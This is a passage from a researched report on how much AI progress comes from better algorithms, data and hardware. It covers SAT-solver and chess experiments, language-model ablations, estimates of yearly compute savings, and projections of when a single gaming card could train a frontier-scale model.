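The kind of data behind a model's expertise affects how much hardware is needed. Anyone can download a well-filtered text collection and get the benefit on a small machine. Distilled data saves its user compute because someone else has already spent it on the teacher model. Expert-written data costs money rather than compute, and companies mostly keep it private.

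### Work with few records and no quick checks

These methods need either records of experts at work or an easy way to check results. The table gives rough judgements for some kinds of work.

| Work | Records to learn from | Checking a result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Billions of lines of public code | Seconds, with automatic tests |
| Mathematics | Many papers and textbooks | Seconds, if the proof is in a form a computer can read |
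| Drafting contracts | Many, though often private | Years, if a dispute ever arises |
| Developing a drug | Many papers, few full accounts of failures | Years of trials |
| Running a company | Few records of the actual reasoning | Years, and luck affects the result |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related prediction that AI will speed up research in mathematics and computer science more than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

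The hardest cases are in the last row. Suppose a chief executive makes 20 major decisions a year and needs five years to see how each turned out. A career provides a few hundred examples, all from different circumstances. More compute can't produce the missing outcomes unless someone has a simulation of markets and employees that is accurate enough to learn from. Diplomacy and choosing which research to pursue have the same problem, but people do get better at all three.

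Byrnes would expect language models to do worst here. He expects a future kind of AI that depends little on training data and could learn such work on the job, as people do. Millidge has a similar view. Developers still need so many hand-made examples and practice environments that he suspects their systems lack the core learning ability a real AGI would have, and he now expects AGI slightly later than he did.

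If Drexler is right that expert work divides into services, developers could train AI on the checkable parts of an executive's job, such as forecasting next month's sales, and leave the rest to people. Those who trust in scale would expect judgement to carry over from fields with plenty of data, much as studying history may make someone a better diplomat. If it does, performance should improve even in fields where developers have collected no special data. Companies choose most of their training data to improve the scores they publish, so a fair test would need a field that none of them had prepared for.

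## Experiments that hold the hardware or the software fixed

Data, software and hardware usually improve together, so comparing an old system with a new one can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers can run an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine, or change only one part of a program. The clearest examples come from problems much simpler than expert work.

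### Logic solvers twenty years apart

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared two teams of three solvers. One team, with solvers from 1996 to 2003, ran on a 2019 server. The other, with solvers from 2016 and 2019, ran on a 1999 PC with a 467-megahertz processor. Every solver attempted the same 200 formulas, with 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each. Fichte and colleagues also ran each team on the other's computer. The table gives the average number of formulas solved.

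| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. If we instead count the formulas that at least one member of a team solved, the teams tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

New software alone added 41 formulas and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138 (bottom right of the table), about twice the sum of the two, as we would expect if software and hardware are complements. Some results for individual solvers also fit this explanation. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had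 tuned it heavily for modern machines. Grasp, the solver from 1996, solved only three more formulas on hardware twenty years newer.

They also tested a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style. One uses a method from the 1960s that tries out values and backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction. It solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. With a program that simplifies each formula beforehand, it solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

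The size of these effects depends on the formulas, and a set with more very easy or very hard ones could give a different balance. The rules also favoured software. Fichte and colleagues used only solvers that run on a single processor core and gave both computers the same small amount of memory, so the new machine could not use much of what hardware makers had added in the meantime. They left out the enormous formulas from recent competitions because the old PC could not have handled them.

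### Chess programs on slower machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke ran Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, on a modern computer and limited the number of positions it could examine to imitate slower machines. He had it play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, and worked out how its Elo rating fell as the limit tightened. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64 percent of the available points.

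Stockfish's rating dropped to Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. The Intel 486DX4, a desktop chip from 1994, performs about 70 million, so an ordinary PC running 2016 software could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimates that better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

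Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and he kept memory constant, which he says may be unrealistic for very old machines. The advantage of the newer software also shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, scaled down worse than Stockfish. It needed about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old type of processor, and he notes that some old machines could not run a large network at all.

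Paul Christiano then asked for the opposite test, an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost 1,000 games in a row to a recent Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the gap. He instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the best processor available for under about $1,000 became eight times faster at running Stockfish.

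Hippke concludes that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress. He divides the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gains from running eight times faster by the gap between the two versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on who rates them. But these ratings appear to come from games at equal speed, so the whole gap is due to software, and the gain from hardware should be added to it. Counting doublings is simpler. In eight years, software provided the equivalent of five doublings of compute and hardware provided three, so hardware's share of the total was a little under 40 percent.

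The answer also depends on the target level of play. Each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the last, so an old program may not reach the modern level on any affordable machine. If the aim is only to match the champion of 1995, faster hardware looks much more important.

### Problems with fixed rules

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of progress in logic solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. She mostly measured total progress and subtracted a rough allowance for hardware, so her figures are less direct than those from experiments that hold the hardware or the software fixed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress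 to hardware, with computing power accounting for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

Grace warns that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones we care about, partly because developers aim at them. For example, it is easier to measure how well a program recognises speech in a particular test than how many everyday situations it can cope with. The choice of problem could also make progress look slower than it usually is. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where Christiano called for the chess experiments, replies that chess is far from a typical AI problem because its unusually long history implies unusually slow progress. A problem that went from impossible to solved within a few years would not provide decades of data.

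The more serious difficulty is that chess and logic have complete rules. Everything the program needs is in the position or the formula, and another program can check the answer. A traditional chess program also takes almost no compute to train, because people wrote most of its rules by hand. A lawyer or a doctor needs a lot of knowledge, and today's machines acquire it through training that takes a lot of compute. Nobody can run a 1999 contract-drafting program on a modern computer to see how much better it does, because no such program existed. To find out how software has changed the hardware requirements of expert work, researchers have to experiment on systems that learn.

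### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for language model training. They wanted to explain an earlier statistical estimate that software had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If the estimate is right, someone should be able to list the inventions responsible and measure what each contributes.

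They began with ablation, which means removing a component or replacing it with an older one to see how much worse the system becomes. They retrained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters with one component changed at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach. These are the compute-equivalent gains they measured for each improvement on its own.

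| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better method of adjusting the parameters (Adam in place of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A better way to represent the order of words | 1.44 |
| A better formula for a unit's output | 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the efficiency gains from individual changes, the usual way to estimate their combined effect, can overestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four changes made since 2017. The predicted efficiency gain for the modern version was 3.55 times, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times.

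They did the same for the whole change from an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to a transformer. LSTMs were the leading type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured difference was a factor of 7.9.

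Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the other parts. Similarly, removing one modern component from an AI model makes that component look more valuable than it was when first introduced. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies gains from separate papers.

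They could not easily test some other improvements on such a small model, so they took figures from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. The experiment with old and new text collections in the previous section showed a gain of 12 from data, though measured with test questions rather than loss. Even with 12 in place of 3, the total would be only about 300.

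### An advantage that grows with compute

A gain measured on a tiny model may not be the same on a large one. So Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss ≈ 1.9 + A ÷ (training compute)^α

The 1.9 is the loss they expect even from a perfect model. A is a constant for each design, and the exponent α determines how quickly additional compute reduces the rest of the loss. They found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute.

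Most improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. This was true of the four newer components in the modern transformer, since the retro transformer had almost the same exponent, 0.089. Changing the method of adjusting the parameters also had little effect on the exponent.

When loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the LSTM's and the transformer's results each form a downward-sloping line, and the transformer's is steeper. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss shows the compute-equivalent gain, which is larger at lower losses.

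Suppose that developers switch to the transformer in 2017, then spend six years buying more chips and invent nothing. Each year's model is further down the steeper line, so an LSTM would need a larger multiple of its compute to reach the same loss. An analyst who uses the LSTM as a reference will report rapid software progress every year. Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the analyst will find an extra tenfold improvement, or almost 40 percent a year, even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

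Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much measured efficiency growth depends on the architecture used as the reference. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have the same twofold advantage every year.

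The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identify is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice, which put most additional compute into larger models, to the Chinchilla rule. The two recommendations produce similar results for moderate training runs, but the difference grows for larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from the formula Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, without training any models. They assumed that developers followed each recommendation, which they admit is unclear for many models.

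Extending everything to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they get:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The rounded factors multiply to slightly more than the total. The 22,000 they set out to explain is 6.5 times the total. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best measured in logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

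### How far the lines can be extended

The main objection is that the experiments were very small compared with the models they are supposed to explain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2e17 FLOP. An RTX 4090 could do that in 40 minutes at full speed. Reaching 1.3e22 FLOP means extending the lines by a factor of 65,000 in compute.

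Small errors in the slopes change the total a lot over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, they got totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the 22,000 they wanted to explain, but also totals that would leave most of it unexplained. They had given a total of 6,930 in the abstract of a conference version, about twice their latest figure. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the total held up better in these tests than the total itself.

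The LSTM may also be better than it looked. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, separately for each design, but could not try every setting at every size. They point out that people long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for transformers, until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, their models read only 128 tokens at a time, which could understate the transformer's advantage, because its ability to look back at earlier text should be more useful in longer passages.

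If the finding is right, better software has helped people with small machines less than people with large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1e16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was perhaps only twentyfold, while hardware improved about 32-fold in a decade. But a gaming card performs 1e16 FLOP in two minutes and could perform 2e20 FLOP in a month. If we extend the lines to 2e20 FLOP, the transformer's advantage is already several hundredfold, so the owner of one card gets much of the benefit, though less than a company with a cluster does.

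*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how small developers might catch up with large ones, assumes for simplicity that software helps everybody equally. It argues that allowing for a change in the exponent would not alter its results. The greater threat to catching up, it says, is that leading companies may keep their improvements secret.

### Other tests on small models

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Chicago studied scale dependence by reviewing the literature and running tests on one small model. The team built a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and added improvements that earlier research suggested would work at any size. Three of them together had a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. One rescales numbers inside the network, another represents the order of words, and the third, FlashAttention,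 reorganises the calculations so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so part of its benefit is faster use of the same hardware.

Josephson contrasts this with the transformer, which he credits with a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He estimates that advances like it account for perhaps 99 percent of the gain so far. His team classified advances partly by whether they appeared only in large models or also in small ones. It did not train models at several sizes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary improvements are worth a few times the compute, but the contrast with large-scale advances depends on other people's estimates.

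One of his examples shows what such tests can miss. Multi-query attention lets parts of a transformer share the intermediate results that the model stores for each token of its context. Josephson's team found no gain in training from it. It does save memory, but researchers who tried it on small models in 2019 had little reason to care about that. The saving can determine whether a model with a long context fits on a gaming card, even though the technique has no compute-equivalent gain.

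Josephson also describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. He attributes the difference to several software improvements, including a mixture-of-experts design, and says the most important ones work best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2. They took that number from earlier papers and acknowledge that newer ways of choosing how many experts to use may help more in larger models.

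Gundlach later estimated the rate of progress with data and model size held fixed, using a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. They use the same text and the same computer with eight data-centre GPUs. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 28 over seven years.

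This is very close to the 1.58 a year that his earlier work with colleagues implies for models trained with about 1e18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. The agreement seems partly due to luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the earlier experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 and the contest data imply 6.8. Some contestants' tricks may only work at this size or for this target, but the result suggests that the ablations missed many small improvements. Gains were about as large in a second contest with a bigger model, so the contest's steady progress did not depend much on scale.

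### GPT-2 for the price of a dinner

Byrnes estimated the gain from better data using nanochat, a training program by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Early in 2026, Karpathy reported that nanochat could train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training took three hours on a computer with eight H100 chips and cost $73 in rent. He estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving roughly every nine months.

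Byrnes guesses how the whole saving breaks down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

We can check the first factor. At the precision common in training, an H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, and one of Google's units performed about 4.2e14. The machines rented for GPT-2 could have done at most 8e21 FLOP in their 168 hours. Nanochat's computer could do at most 9e19 in three hours, about 95 times less, which leaves a factor of about 6 for cheaper hardware. So Byrnes's division between hardware and everything else looks sound. An RTX 4090 that used its speed equally well would need about 12 days for the nanochat run, if the program fits in its memory. It would need about three years to match the hardware time that went into GPT-2.

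The division of the remaining 100 is much less certain. If learning algorithms had improved as fast as they did in the speedrun, they would account for a factor of 28, leaving less than 4 for code and data together. But the speedrun measures loss on one fixed collection of text, so nobody can win it with better data. Karpathy measured nanochat on test questions and trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, while GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A large contribution from data is therefore more plausible for nanochat.

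Byrnes expects the savings from code to run out, because programmers can't keep a chip busy more than 100 percent of the time or store a parameter in less than one bit. New chips require new optimization, but much of it only restores the efficiency of the old setup. He also thinks that improvements to learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction of its scaling rule, add up to less than a factor of ten. He takes this as modest support for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with a given method, data and hardware, and so would not need decades to make a new kind of AI efficient.

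The speedrun is some evidence against this view. Years after GPT-2, contestants kept finding substantial savings on a method that many capable people had already worked on. The 28-fold saving is still small compared with 22,000-fold, and some of it may not carry over to other models, but it is several times what Byrnes allows for in his account of nanochat.

Nanochat is also an example of catch-up progress. Karpathy knew which design, settings and kind of data would work because other people had already found out, often with much larger computers. Preparing the data also took a large model. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade sample pages, then trained a small program to imitate its grades and filter the rest.

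## Statistical estimates of software progress

Rerunning the largest training runs with old methods would cost far too much, so researchers study existing models. For each model, they need its estimated training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date. They then try to estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same ability.

Researchers estimate software progress in two main ways. In the first, they choose a test score, find the models that set new records for reaching it with the least compute, and fit a trend line to those records. In the second, they fit a formula that relates ability to both compute and time, and count the improvement that compute doesn't explain as software progress.

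### The least compute that reached a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the first method on image recognition. Their target was AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used to win the 2012 contest. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown retrained many later networks, mostly from published code, and counted the FLOP each needed to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and did half as much computation in each pass.

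A 44-fold saving in seven years means the compute required halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown calculate that Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Even this fairly clean measurement depends on details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its makers had stopped at 62, the measured saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps, which often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four but made little difference to their final accuracy.

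They also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, so software accounts for the remaining factor of 25. The estimate assumes that a software saving measured at AlexNet's modest level of performance applies equally to the largest runs.

### Separating compute from time

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the second method to more than a hundred vision models and found that software progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper took the Chinchilla formula and replaced its counts of parameters and tokens with "effective" counts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a billion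 parameters in 2020 count for more than a billion in 2015.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept those that best predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. This rate is the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain with their experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues still concluded that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

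The calculation is easier to follow in a simpler version by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a measure of ability that works over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. From the scores of 179 models on 38 tests, they gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that:

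C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute. Setting the old and new capabilities equal gives:

old F ÷ new F = e^(Δb ÷ k)

To estimate k, Ho, Denain and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes four models of different sizes that Meta trained in much the same way, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = e^1.77, or a factor of about 6.

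The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k raises the estimate for two reasons. Compute explains less of the improvement, which makes Δb larger, and the formula then divides Δb by a smaller number. Including the statistical uncertainty in each generation, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

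Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. The main estimate leaves out distilled models, and including them gives a gain of about 5. Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models count as the frontier. This approach probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the first method on the same data and got gains from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of 10.

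### Estimates above ten a year

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an average of ten tests from the company Artificial Analysis. For each of a dozen score levels, he drew a line showing the compute required over time. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year between 2023 and 2025. When he averaged the lines, giving more weight to those he trusted more, he got a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounds to 60. His best guess after considering other evidence is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

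In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He is more confident that the true figure is at least severalfold a year, because different methods and datasets agree on this. He also gives an example that doesn't depend on a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Comparing this improvement with the effect of compute on other GPT models suggests a 2- to 5-fold gain a year.

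| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision, about ten years to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading language models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
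| MIRI | Catch-up in language models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 around a guess of 20 |
| Ho's review | Language models, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are different kinds of interval, and the narrow ones may be too narrow. When researchers recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with newer data, it widened to between 1.5 and 64. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a range of 2 to 6 a year, close to the study's original interval.

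### Why the figures differ

MIRI measured catch-up progress, while Ho, Denain and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far better software advances the frontier. This difference affects whether distilled models belong in the data. Distillation can match a known ability with little compute, but it doesn't help anyone build the first model with that ability. Scher includes distilled models because future developers will also be able to learn from existing models. That seems right for measuring catch-up, but a distilled model's compute total leaves out the compute spent on the larger model it learned from.

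Catch-up also looks faster when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary. Grok 3 set the starting point for one of Scher's lines, and Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of software progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

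A commenter on Scher's post argued that such wasteful models drove his results, naming Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the average had moved a lot for the loss of two models. The median is therefore the safer of Scher's two results. Both then forecast how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher expected a 20-fold fall and the commenter a 13-fold fall, so they disagreed much more about the method than about what would happen.

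Errors in the compute estimates also matter. This method picks out the models that seem to have used the least compute, so a model is likely to end up on the line if its compute estimate is far too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 a year, largely because of a couple of database errors. Some lines also rest on very few models. The steepest, at nearly 30,000 a year, covers less than eight months.

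The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately excluded it, so their figure misses most of the gains from teaching models to reason. Ho's review estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. The newer studies include these gains in ability but count little of the compute used for post-training, because companies rarely publish how much they use.

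Reasoning also moves some of the computation from training to use. Scher checked his result by comparing two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8e23 FLOP to train, 11 times less than Qwen2.5-72B, and surpassed it seven and a half months later, which corresponds to a gain of about 46-fold a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the ten tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher thinks the extra tokens matter little for catastrophic risk, since running a model for one task usually costs little. They matter more for someone who wants to do expert work all day on one gaming card.

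Finally, developers may have improved models' test scores more than their ability to do the work the tests represent. The index Scher used includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, and hardly anyone trained models to do this in 2023. The choice of test makes a large difference even when researchers look only at the best results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If software were cutting the compute needed for every ability tenfold each year, the limits on those four tests should have risen too, unless scores were already close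 to the maximum. This is good evidence against applying one yearly rate of software progress to all kinds of expert work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test by a factor of 3.2 each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate, which is based on the price of using models rather than on training compute, is also at the low end.

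### If better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, identifies a deeper problem with the second method. The formula of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill points out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are.

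If one laboratory has both better algorithms and ten times as much compute as its rival, the formula attributes all of its model's large advantage to compute. Because this overestimates the effect of compute, it attributes too little of the improvement over time to software, and the estimated yearly rate of software progress is too low. If a laboratory with better algorithms instead saves money by doing a small training run that is still enough to beat its rivals, the formula underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the rate of software progress.

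Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger. He simulated both, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The method estimated only 16.5 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

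He also gives one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for the effect of more data is about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their collection of models. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Because the gains compound, dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the yearly gain from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.1.

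A correction that large is hard to believe. Gundlach compared GPT-2 with the NanoGPT speedrun records of 2026 and found an average saving of 1.6-fold a year over seven years. He held the data and the model size fixed, so differences in how much compute laboratories choose can't explain that saving. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models they collected. Still, Ho wrote in his review that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

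Whitfill recommends running experiments, or finding an event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their algorithms. Estimating k within one family of models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, also avoids much of the problem, though their estimate depends on 12 Llama models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) instead gives each developer its own level of software quality. This prevents a company whose software is always better than its rivals' from distorting the estimated effect of compute, but a company that buys more chips whenever its algorithms improve could still distort it.

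The same paper tests whether the effect of compute has changed over time, as it would if scale-dependent improvements explained much of the progress. The estimates are higher for later periods, but the differences could be due to chance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless rejects the usual formula, arguing that software progress has mostly favoured large training runs.

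### From a data centre to one gaming card

The yearly rate matters to governments that might want to limit dangerous AI by capping the size of training runs. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that they would have to keep lowering the cap as software improved. He thinks control through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

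We can estimate when one card could repeat a training run of 1e26 FLOP, a total that the largest runs have now probably exceeded. At its full speed of 8.3e13 FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 performs 2.15e20 FLOP in 30 days. The compute required therefore has to fall by a factor of about 465,000, and the time this takes is:

years = ln(465,000) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute)

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until a month on one card is enough | Years until a year on one card is enough |
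|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

At the rates in Ho's interval, 2- to 50-fold a year, the month-long run would be about 3 to 19 years away. If Whitfill's ninefold correction were right, it would be more than a century away. Better gaming cards would shorten all these times. If hardware improved 32-fold a decade, the 12 years at the slowest rate in the table would fall to nine.

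The table extends the trends much further than anyone has observed them. Each of Scher's lines covers less than two and a half years and falls by less than a factor of 1,000. Much of the fall may also come from distillation and from data that larger models generated. If so, the owner of the card would need access to those models, and might make much slower progress without them. If scale-dependent improvements caused much of the measured progress, the gains would also shrink as the training run got smaller.

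Memory is a more concrete obstacle, because one card has room to train only about 1.5 billion parameters. In 30 days at full speed, it could train a model of that size on about 24 billion tokens. Better software might let such a small model reason as well as a much larger one, but if Li is right that it barely helps with obscure facts, the model would probably have to look up many of the details an expert knows. Even an accurate projection of the model's average test score might therefore not show whether it can do an expert's job.

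## What already runs on consumer hardware

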